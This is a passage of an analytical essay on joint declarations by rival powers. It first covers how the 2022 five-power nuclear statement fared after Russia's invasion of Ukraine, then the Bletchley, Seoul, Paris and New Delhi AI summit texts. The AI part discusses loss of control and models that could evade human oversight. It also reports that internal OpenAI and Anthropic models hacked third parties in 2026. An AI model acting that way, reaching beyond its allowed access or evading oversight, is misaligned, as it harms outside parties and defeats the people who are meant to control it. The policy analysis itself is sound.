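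Cronberg treated the clause as a description, but the leaders had written that nuclear weapons "should" serve defensive purposes, which sets a standard their policies can fail to meet. Gittings hoped critics would use the text in this way. He argued that if a nuclear war must never be fought, the threat behind deterrence is either a bluff or a real intention to do what must never be done. Interviewers could now ask a defence minister from any of the five states which it was. Defenders of deterrence would answer that they make the threat so that nobody ever has to carry it out. Reagan similarly said in his 1984 State of the Union address that the only value of nuclear weapons lay in making sure they were never used, and then raised the idea of abolishing them. The five states kept the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons but set no date for reaching it.

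## The nuclear sentence after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, just over seven weeks after Vladimir Putin and the other four leaders had affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. No declaration of this kind had faced a harder test. Russia was now fighting a large war in Europe while the United States, Britain and France armed its opponent, and China had announced a "no limits" friendship with Russia earlier that month.

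### From the invasion to the autumn alarm

On the morning of the invasion, Putin warned other countries that they would face consequences unlike any in their history if they interfered. In the same speech he called Russia one of the world's most powerful nuclear states. Three days later he ordered his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, to put the country's deterrence forces on a "special mode of combat duty", a phrase that Western analysts did not recognise from published Russian doctrine. The defence ministry added staff at command posts. American officials saw no unusual movement of weapons and did not change their own alert level.

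In January the five leaders had promised in the *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* to look for diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontations and strengthen "stability and predictability". Putin's alert order is hard to reconcile with that promise, because other governments had to guess what it meant. His threat of 24 February is less clearly at odds with the statement, because the leaders had also written that nuclear weapons should "deter aggression", and Putin could claim to be deterring an attack by NATO. That clause is of little use when governments disagree about who the aggressor is.

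The delayed NPT Review Conference opened in New York on 1 August. Putin sent it a message affirming that a nuclear war could have no winners and that nobody should ever unleash one. On the same day the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and France called on Russia to stop its dangerous nuclear rhetoric and recommit "in words and deeds" to the January statement. They repeated its clause about defensive purposes and condemned anyone who used nuclear threats for coercion or blackmail. Both sides were now appealing to the same text. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recall in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that this conference failed when Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

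In September the Ukrainian army broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv. On 21 September Putin announced a partial mobilisation and said Russia would use every means available if its territorial integrity were threatened, adding that this was not a bluff. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, although Ukraine still held parts of all of them. By Russia's account, Ukrainian soldiers were therefore already on Russian territory. Of all Putin's threats that year, this one fits the January text worst, because keeping newly seized land is hard to describe as a defensive purpose.

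Several accounts report that American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent, but the accounts link the figure to different events. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) writes that this was the chance Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. David Sanger of the New York Times reported something similar in 2024. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) links the estimate to the possible encirclement of Russian troops around Kherson, and reports that it followed earlier estimates of 5 and 10 per cent.

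All these 50 per cent figures are conditional. If Ukraine had one chance in ten of threatening Crimea that autumn, the estimate adds only five percentage points to the overall risk, though that would still be alarming. Joe Biden told Democratic donors on 6 October that the world had not been so close to "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis, and William Burns, then CIA director, later said the risk had been genuine.

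Later that month Shoigu called Western defence ministers and alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France rejected this in a second joint statement and said nobody would be fooled if Russia used the allegation as a pretext for escalation.

### How Russia could threaten and still affirm

The 1985 sentence rules out fighting a nuclear war, and Putin was not fighting one. Every government that relies on nuclear deterrence threatens to use its weapons in some circumstances. All five signatories made such threats before January 2022 and have made them since.

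Limited nuclear use is a harder case. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a single Russian strike on its army might not have drawn a nuclear response. Matthew Bunn of Harvard notes that a leader might expect such a strike to prevent a devastating defeat and frighten the other side out of responding. A leader who believes this can sincerely agree that nobody can win a nuclear war, because he doesn't expect his strike to start one.

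Diplomats are aware of the difference between a nuclear war and the use of a nuclear weapon. At the Review Conference of May 2026, they discussed a draft paragraph about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of "any use of" nuclear weapons. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), the American delegation asked to strike those three words and refer to nuclear war instead, in line with the treaty's preamble.

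The sentence can even make threats more effective. A crisis is often more like chicken, where each side wants the other to give way, than like the restraint game. Suppose North gains one point if it stands firm and South gives way, and loses one point if it gives way and South stands firm. If both give way, neither gains anything. If both stand firm, they fight a nuclear war and each loses 100 points.

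Let *q* be North's estimate of the probability that South will stand firm. Standing firm is then worth (1 − *q*) − 100*q* to North, and giving way is worth −*q*. North does better to give way whenever *q* is above 1 per cent. If a nuclear war meant a loss of only 10 points, North would give way only when *q* was above 10 per cent. So the worse North thinks a nuclear war would be, the less credible South's threat has to be to make North give way. South's threat also becomes less credible if South is known to think a nuclear war would be just as bad, but a leader who has just started a large war may seem reckless enough to leave a 1 per cent chance of standing firm.

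Russian officials have used the sentence in roughly this way. On 2 November 2022 the Russian foreign ministry declared that it was guided by the principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the same statement, according to NDTV, it called on the other nuclear powers to "abandon dangerous attempts to infringe on each other's vital interests". Three years later at the United Nations, Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, explicitly linked the two, saying that nuclear powers had to put the principle "into practice" by respecting one another's core interests and addressing the "root causes" of their disputes.

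On this reading, a government that arms Ukraine departs from the 1985 sentence because it risks a clash between nuclear powers. Russia can then affirm the sentence while warning of nuclear war. The wording allows this, and a cynical reader might say that a government intent on intimidation has good reason to remind its opponents that nobody would win a nuclear war.

### The words in November

By November, Russian officials had softened their tone. On 27 October Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine and claimed it had never discussed doing so. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 6* (2022) describes the foreign ministry's statement of 2 November as part of the Kremlin's collective de-escalation of rhetoric.

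In that statement the ministry "fully" reaffirmed the five-power text. TASS also quotes the ministry as limiting nuclear use to a response to weapons of mass destruction or to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. The condition for conventional attacks was the one in Russia's 2020 doctrine, and it was much narrower than the threat to territorial integrity that Putin had spoken of in September. The ministry didn't withdraw Putin's words, but anyone who compared the two statements could see that it had stepped back from them.

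The change of tone was uneven. In a statement to a European security forum in Vienna on the same day, Russia (2022) repeated the dirty bomb allegation and accused its opponents of atomic blackmail.

Two days later the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, visited Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that the international community should jointly oppose using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and that a nuclear war must not be fought. He wanted to prevent a nuclear crisis in Eurasia. He did not name Russia, the only country in Eurasia then making such threats about an ongoing war. Biden met Xi in Bali on 14 November. The White House reported that they had agreed on much the same points, but the Chinese account left these out. The next day the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, that Russia's recent reaffirmation showed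 a rational and responsible attitude.

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, published their declaration in Bali on 16 November. The Arms Control Association's *G-20 Condemns Nuclear Threats* reports that only "most members" condemned the war in Ukraine. But the leaders wrote without that qualification that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Lavrov called the declaration politicised, but Russia did not block it.

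The Bali wording covers threats and the use of a single weapon, which the 1985 sentence leaves out. It was also common knowledge that Russia had not blocked it. But read literally, the wording condemns the deterrence policies of every nuclear power in the G20. The American, British, French and Indian governments presumably took it to mean Russia's kind of threat and not their own. Russia, which denied having threatened anybody, could also read it as excluding its own conduct.

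### Why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon

The public statements of November cannot have prompted Putin to say that he saw no need for nuclear weapons, because he said it on 27 October, eight days before Xi met Scholz and almost three weeks before the Bali declaration. The three Western governments had appealed to the January text in August, but Putin made his most explicit threat seven weeks later. Xi and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had both raised concerns about the war with him in mid-September, also before that threat. At most, the November statements made it more awkward for him to repeat his September threats.

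Chinese officials may have had more influence in private. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that Washington had reason to believe China had told Russia not to "go there". Other American officials have credited both China and India. None of them has published the evidence, and Washington, having asked for Beijing's help, had some interest in reporting that the request had worked. Even if Blinken was right, this would show that a private message from an important partner mattered, not that the declaration did.

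Washington was also sending private messages. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in late September that the United States had warned Moscow directly of the "catastrophic consequences" of using nuclear weapons. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to Shoigu twice in three days in October, and Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara in November. Kurizaki's argument about private threats applies here, since Putin could heed such a warning without anyone seeing him do so.

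Russia also had military reasons for restraint. Ukrainian troops were spread out, so one small nuclear weapon might not have stopped them, and the fallout could have reached Russian soldiers and land that Putin had just claimed. NATO might have attacked Russian forces in response.

Perhaps Russia never needed to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Its mobilisation brought in hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and by 11 November its army had withdrawn from the city of Kherson across the Dnipro river, avoiding the encirclement in Woodward's account. There was no assault on Crimea either. Russia's threats were also having some effect without being carried out. The United States had refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and was holding back some long-range missiles, partly because it feared escalation.

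These explanations are compatible, and the fact that Russia used no nuclear weapon is only weak evidence for one over another. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the public statements halved the risk of nuclear use that autumn, from 10 to 5 per cent, or left it at 10 per cent. After seeing no nuclear use, the observer should raise the probability that the statements reduced the risk from 50 to only about 51 per cent, because non-use was likely in either case. Only documents or testimony from Moscow could establish whether the statements had an effect. On the public evidence, the military and political explanations are enough to account for non-use without the declaration.

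### A looser doctrine and the end of New START

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, though he promised to respect its numerical limits. That March he and Xi reaffirmed the five-power statement in Moscow and declared that nuclear powers should not station their weapons abroad. Four days later Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He justified this by saying that the United States had long kept some in allied European countries.

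On 19 November 2024, shortly after Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia, Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. It allowed Russia to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that posed a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, whereas the previous doctrine had required a threat to the existence of the Russian state. Russia would also treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, wording that plainly described Ukraine and its suppliers.

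With the new doctrine, Putin made something close to his September 2022 threat official policy and dropped the narrower condition his foreign ministry had set out when it reaffirmed the five-power statement of January 2022. That statement contains no rule about when a government may use nuclear weapons, so the doctrine did not contradict it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for at least another year if the United States did the same. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said the offer also depended on American restraint in other areas that could upset the balance, and he listed missile defence among Russia's grievances. Such a promise has the problem Aumann described, because Russia would want the United States to keep the limits whether or not Russia meant to keep them. The United States had no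 inspectors in Russia to check compliance, since inspections had stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

The two governments did not agree to keep observing the limits. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. In its disarmament statement to the Review Conference in May, the United States (2026) blamed Russia's suspension for undermining the treaty. Putin and Xi blamed Washington in a joint statement on 20 May, according to The Star's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (2026). In January 2022 all three governments had stressed the importance of preserving arms control agreements and complying with them. This was one of the few passages that outsiders could check against events, and the governments had not kept to it.

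### New York, 2026

In March 2026, a month before the next Review Conference, Thomas Countryman, a former American arms control official, wrote in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that even restating the 1985 sentence without elaboration would help. He thought this was probably unachievable, because each of the five nuclear-weapon states would insist on adding explanatory text. The five had issued no agreed joint statement since 2022, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

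Separately, China and Russia were eager to affirm the sentence. Sun (2026), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, called on all five nuclear-weapon states to keep implementing the January 2022 statement and to reaffirm the sentence. Belousov (2026), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, said Russia remained convinced that nuclear war "must never be fought", and accused the three Western powers of moving away from the commitments of 2022. The Russian Mission to the UN published a similar appeal on behalf of the Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states. The Russians left "cannot be won" out of both texts. The omission probably means little, because on 18 May their delegation called a draft paragraph containing the whole sentence acceptable.

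That day's debate best shows where the other signatories stood. In the draft, governments would reaffirm the sentence and recognise "the urgent need" to avert a nuclear war. China accepted this. France asked to put the sentence in quotation marks and delete the word "urgent". Britain agreed, explaining that the sentence came from a longer statement by Reagan and Gorbachev and should not appear out of context. Its delegate did not mention that Britain had affirmed the sentence in its own name in 2022. Quotation marks would have made the sentence a citation of Reagan and Gorbachev rather than a commitment by the states in the room. Mexico asked why averting a nuclear war would not be urgent.

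Iran wanted the sentence placed next to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. It had an obvious interest in connecting the two, because the United States and Israel, both nuclear powers, had been at war with Iran since 28 February.

The American delegation did not comment on the sentence or include it in its disarmament statement of 1 May. In that statement, the delegation remarked that it was one thing to "simply talk about preventing nuclear war" and another to act. But on the last day, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American representative said his government had been prepared to join the final draft, which retained the sentence. So in 2026 China and Russia promoted the sentence, Britain and France accepted it with reservations about how it was presented, and the United States was willing to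 sign a text that contained it but did not repeat it itself.

The sentence gained prominence as the text around it grew weaker. In an earlier draft, governments urged the nuclear powers to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert. By 21 May, governments were asking the nuclear powers only to "explore voluntary measures". The conference president, Do Hung Viet, had meanwhile moved the sentence from the preamble to the first operative paragraph. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, called this a "rhetorical offset". Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, had worked together to remove specific commitments. The final draft instead called for dialogue that acknowledged "each other's security interests and concerns", a phrase from the closing lines of the January 2022 statement.

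None of this wording took effect. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward. It was the third Review Conference in a row to fail. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five's unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

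### Empty words or a standard?

Anyone who relied on the January 2022 statement to predict Russia's actions would have been badly misled. This is the main reason to call the statement empty. The negotiations in New York strengthen the case, because in 2026 all five states were willing to accept the sentence while refusing almost everything that might have given it practical effect.

The statement arguably also gave other governments a standard for condemning Russia's threats. In August 2022 the three Western powers could hold Putin to a text he had endorsed that January as well as to their own demands. They relied at least as much on the clause about defensive purposes, which the five had added in 2022, as on Reagan's sentence. The statement was probably more useful to China, because Xi did not want to criticise Putin by name and could instead oppose nuclear threats by appealing to a principle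 that Putin had accepted twice. Russia could also back away from its September language by citing its own established position, which was less humiliating than yielding to Washington.

But the critics could cite other standards. The UN Charter prohibits threats of force, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 Russia had given Ukraine security assurances in return for the removal of the Soviet nuclear weapons left on Ukrainian territory. When Ukraine (2026) and 42 other states condemned Russia's "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" at the Review Conference, they cited that memorandum and the Helsinki principles of 1975. Britain and France had signed both the condemnation and the five-power statement, but the condemnation did not mention the statement, which Russia was by then quoting against them.

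The second conclusion therefore holds for the autumn of 2022, when the statement was recent and China was willing to use its language, but less so for later years. There is still no good evidence that the condemnation changed a decision in Moscow. Russia reaffirmed the statement with a narrow condition for nuclear use, then adopted a broader condition within about two years. Its diplomats continued to recommend the statement to other countries.

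## The Bletchley Declaration and later summit texts on AI risk

Rival powers next agreed on a statement about a shared danger on 1 November 2023, when the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Russia did not take part. The signatories met at Bletchley Park, the English country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

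### Who agreed to the text

The British government convened the two-day AI Safety Summit to discuss "frontier" AI, its name for the most capable general-purpose models. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China over the objections of some in his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss, who asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

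Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, represented the United States. Neither Biden nor Xi attended. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries agreed to the declaration on the first day, and Britain published it at once. The text ends with a list of "the countries represented" instead of signatures. As a joint text by governments, many of which had sent ministers, it differed in rank from the Geneva statement, which two leaders presented side by side. A Chinese general could reasonably wonder whether a text accepted by a science vice-minister applied to him.

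The second day's meeting was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, who met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss testing new models for dangers. China, which had joined the declaration describing those dangers, is not on the list, so it took no part in this more practical discussion.

### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

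The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is more than a thousand words long and covers topics such as fairness, privacy and development as well as frontier AI. Several passages concern frontier AI, but only one paragraph describes its dangers in any detail. The governments acknowledge there the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models. They do not define "catastrophic" or use the word anywhere else in the declaration.

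They also wrote that substantial risks "may arise" from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, so a misaligned system might do serious damage that even its makers didn't intend. But "issues of control" is a mild phrase that could describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction as well as a system that nobody can switch off.

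Some newspapers and trade groups made the declaration sound stronger than it was. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the governments had agreed that AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", a phrase not in the declaration. *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023), from the British trade body ADS, described an agreement to "collectively manage" the risks. But the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each of them to decide what is appropriate, and they expected their policies to differ according to "national circumstances".

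The two main rivals had each already made this acknowledgement. China published an initiative on AI governance two weeks before the summit that called for AI to remain under human control. Biden signed an executive order two days before the summit that covered models able to evade human control through deception. Each government could read what the other had written. Reagan and Brezhnev had similarly each rejected the idea of winning a nuclear war before 1985.

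At Bletchley, the United States and China accepted the same words in front of each other and 27 other participants. This made it common knowledge that all these governments had publicly acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from advanced AI and possible problems in controlling it. Any official who later dismissed the subject as science fiction would be contradicting their own government's published position.

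The declaration did not make it common knowledge how likely any government thought a catastrophe was, which matters a great deal in a race. In the harder version of the restraint game, a government that races alone earns 10 points, so it races whatever the other does. Suppose that if either side races, there is also a probability *r* that someone loses control of a system and both sides lose 100 points. If South races, North still does 7 points worse by holding back, since South's system can go wrong whatever North does. If South holds back, North earns 9 by holding back too and 10 − 100*r* by racing.

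| Probability that racing leads to loss of control (*r*) | Value of racing alone | How sure North must be that South will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5 | No confidence is enough |
| 2% | 8 | More than 87.5% |
| 10% | 0 | More than about 44% |

A government could sincerely endorse the Bletchley sentence at any of these values of *r*, because a risk of half a per cent is still a potential for catastrophic harm. North also has to guess South's estimate. If South puts the danger at half a per cent, it will race, and if North knows this, North will race too, even if it puts the danger at 10 per cent.

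The governments also did not promise to hold back, or say whether they expected one another to. At Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev at least said they would not seek military superiority. The nearest equivalent in the Bletchley Declaration is addressed to companies, and gives developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

### A known weapon and a forecast

In 1985 there was ample evidence of what nuclear weapons could do. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), on Henry Kissinger's website, begins with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the long period of nuclear restraint that followed. Both superpowers had also tested hundreds of warheads and could count each other's missiles.

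The claim that a nuclear war "cannot be won" was also a forecast, since no two nuclear powers had ever fought a war, and Gorbachev feared that Reagan's missile shield might prove it wrong. But he and Reagan were extrapolating from something they had seen. In 2023 no AI system had done anything close to the harm described at Bletchley, and the governments wrote that the capabilities in question were "not fully understood" and "hard to predict".

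Many experts put the chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, while others thought the idea absurd. When more than a hundred specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology met at Asilomar in California, the organisers were trying to bridge what the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* calls a "gaping disconnect" between two ways of thinking about AI risk, one of which starts from extinction or a loss of control over the human future. A public declaration cannot make it common knowledge that a danger is real when experts disagree about whether it is.

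Another difference is that the 1985 sentence lowered the apparent value of getting ahead, while the Bletchley text opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. The governments at Bletchley had little choice but to acknowledge these opportunities, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that, for this reason, scholars mostly decline to call competition over AI as a whole an arms race.

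A better Cold War parallel may be the fear of accidents. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* compares frontier AI safety with the superpowers' agreement that a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating. Neither side could gain from such a launch, so neither had a reason to mislead the other about wanting to avoid it. I think the comparison fits loss of control over AI fairly well as long as the accident would hurt everyone, although a government may still risk an accident for the sake of a lead.

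The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Beijing feels this fear as Moscow did. Its *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that American and Soviet talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, and that China never went through anything comparable.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties, one of them the AI company Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calling the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but American officials trying to persuade Chinese officials about the risk of losing control can now point to actual events, while those at Bletchley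 had only forecasts.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The governments at Bletchley looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met in Seoul that May. On the first day, the ten countries and the EU that had held the leaders' session at Bletchley agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On the second day, ministers issued a broader text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), on behalf of 27 countries and the EU. Mexico and New Zealand had joined since Bletchley, and Brazil, Ireland and China were no longer on the list.

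The ministers in Seoul were more specific than their predecessors. They wrote of "severe risks", including AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and of models that could "evade human oversight", according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). The second phrase comes much closer to describing a loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration's "issues of control". China did not endorse the ministers' statement, for reasons that are unclear. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) interprets China's absence as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits, but notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul.

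France and India chaired the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement described Bletchley and Seoul as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" (AI Action Summit, 2025). It omitted catastrophic harm and control, and the only risks it committed signatories to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

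The two refusals had different explanations. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) says his remarks hinted that the Trump administration might abandon the multilateral approach. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, which the British government denied.

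That summer the Trump administration's AI Action Plan criticised international efforts that promoted vague "codes of conduct", as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports. The Bletchley Declaration, which the Biden administration had endorsed, favoured cooperation, where appropriate, on "common principles and codes of conduct".

The United States and Britain resumed endorsing the summit texts in New Delhi in February 2026. China also endorsed the New Delhi text, and Russia endorsed one in the series for the first time. The published list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave a slightly lower count on the day the text was published, before some endorsers had joined.

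The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "control", but it contains "voluntary" ten times. One sentence seems to descend from the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments called it "especially urgent" to improve their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them". In New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without mentioning actions to address them.

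| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | On the gravest dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "Severe risks"; models that could "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Nothing specific |
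| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and IFAD | Yes | Yes | "Potential security aspects" |

So Washington and Beijing have endorsed the same summit text twice, and only the first of the two mentions catastrophe.

### What a missing phrase tells other governments

When the United States ignored Russia's draft of the nuclear sentence in 2018, everyone knew which words it was declining to repeat. Its refusal to sign the Paris text was much harder to interpret, because that text had no sentence on catastrophic harm. A government could reject it and still agree with everything in the Bletchley Declaration. Britain's stated complaint implied that the text was too weak on security. The American refusal instead indicated how far the new administration wanted to work through large international meetings.

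An omission from a text with many endorsers is weak evidence of any one endorser's view. Suppose each participant independently has a 3 per cent chance of rejecting a sentence on catastrophic risk. The chance that nobody rejects it is about 41 per cent with Bletchley's 29 participants and about 7 per cent with New Delhi's 89. The sentence would probably have been dropped as the group grew, even if nearly everyone still agreed with it. The host may also never have proposed it. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that circulated in Brussels nine days before the declaration's official date, already had the final wording on security, so nobody struck out the word "catastrophic" in New Delhi.

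Still, the omission creates doubt. Governments had changed in both Washington and London since 2023. A Chinese official who wants to know whether the American government still acknowledges a catastrophic risk from AI can find the acknowledgement in a text from Biden's time, but not in a newer one from Trump's time. He cannot tell whether the Americans have changed their minds about the risk or only given it lower priority. He also knows that his American counterpart has the same doubt about China, which did not sign up to the Seoul wording. No government has retracted the Bletchley sentence, but each can be less sure than in 2023 that the others would still stand by it.

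Repeating the nuclear sentence word for word had protected it from this kind of erosion, because diplomats noticed when Russia left out half of it or Britain asked for quotation marks. The AI summit hosts wrote a new text each time, so no phrase about AI became a similar focal point.

### A report, some institutes and a complaint about vagueness

The Bletchley summit had practical results, though it is hard to tell whether they came from the declaration or from the meeting itself. The participants supported a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, where states resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, with an advisory panel that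 included experts nominated by the American and Chinese governments.

Unlike the declaration, such a report can give officials in Washington and Beijing shared evidence about the danger. If both sides read it, and each knows that the other is reading it, their estimates of the danger should have less reason to differ. But the report summarises what scientists know and where they disagree. It does not include any government's own estimate, which North needs to guess what South will do.

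Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the time of the summit. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed, and in Seoul leaders announced a network of them. Sunak boasted to China Daily (2024) and other media that "numerous countries followed suit". The network grew out of the leaders' group that did not include China. In 2025 both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The British one replaced it with "security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The summit texts also moved away from Bletchley's vocabulary.

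Critics usually complain that the declaration was too vague to guide anyone's conduct. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, welcomed the number of countries involved and hoped for later agreements "with teeth". It is hard to name anything a government could have done in the following three years that would have violated the text. Neither training a far more powerful model nor releasing one without tests would have done so. As in Geneva, the plan to meet again was the part that outsiders could most easily check.

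The declaration also had to be vague for both the United States and China to sign it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a rough message between parties with partly opposed interests can be believable when a precise one would not be. The ministers' statement at Seoul was more precise and China did not sign it, although one case cannot show that the precision was the reason. Neither rival could learn from the vague text how much the other feared the danger, or what it would give up to avoid it.

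### Proposals for a leaders' sentence on loss of control

Several people have suggested that the American and Chinese presidents should address AI risk themselves. In May 2026, during Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, a columnist for Townhall, a conservative American website, wanted them to issue "a single sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk". Each side would also name an official to set up ways to coordinate. The columnist argued that a threat to both countries was a basis for cooperation even without trust.

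That September Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a joint statement "affirming their concerns about risks from misalignment and loss of control". They also proposed that the presidents commit to talks on pacing the frontier, meaning slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up.

Neither proposal gives the exact sentence for leaders to declare. A sentence modelled on the 1985 original would need a judgement of fact and a rule, perhaps that nobody can win a race to build AI that nobody can control, and that nobody should ever build it. People outside government have come closer to writing such a rule. In July 2026 the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* declared that no government should permit AI systems to improve themselves with full automation unless people had the means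 to monitor and halt them. A petition of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely, along with strong public support, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The petition's preamble, quoted in *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, says the aim is "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to build it. Such knowledge can embolden people who share the view, but neither president can learn from it what the other intends.

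The case for a joint sentence from the leaders rests on self-interest. Conner, Murphy and Fritz argue that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that Beijing probably worries most about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. They also cite Xi's public call to keep AI always under human control. If both governments already consider the danger great enough to prefer mutual restraint, and each doubts only that the other does, a public sentence addresses that doubt. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed such a doubt on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

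His remark also shows the weakness of the idea. Bessent was worried about what China would do, and Xi could sincerely call loss of control a grave danger while expecting Chinese engineers to avoid it. Aumann's objection applies here too, and critics of cooperation make a practical version of it. According to the Center for American Progress, they fear that China would not act in good faith, that nobody could monitor or enforce a deal, and that the United States would end up weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

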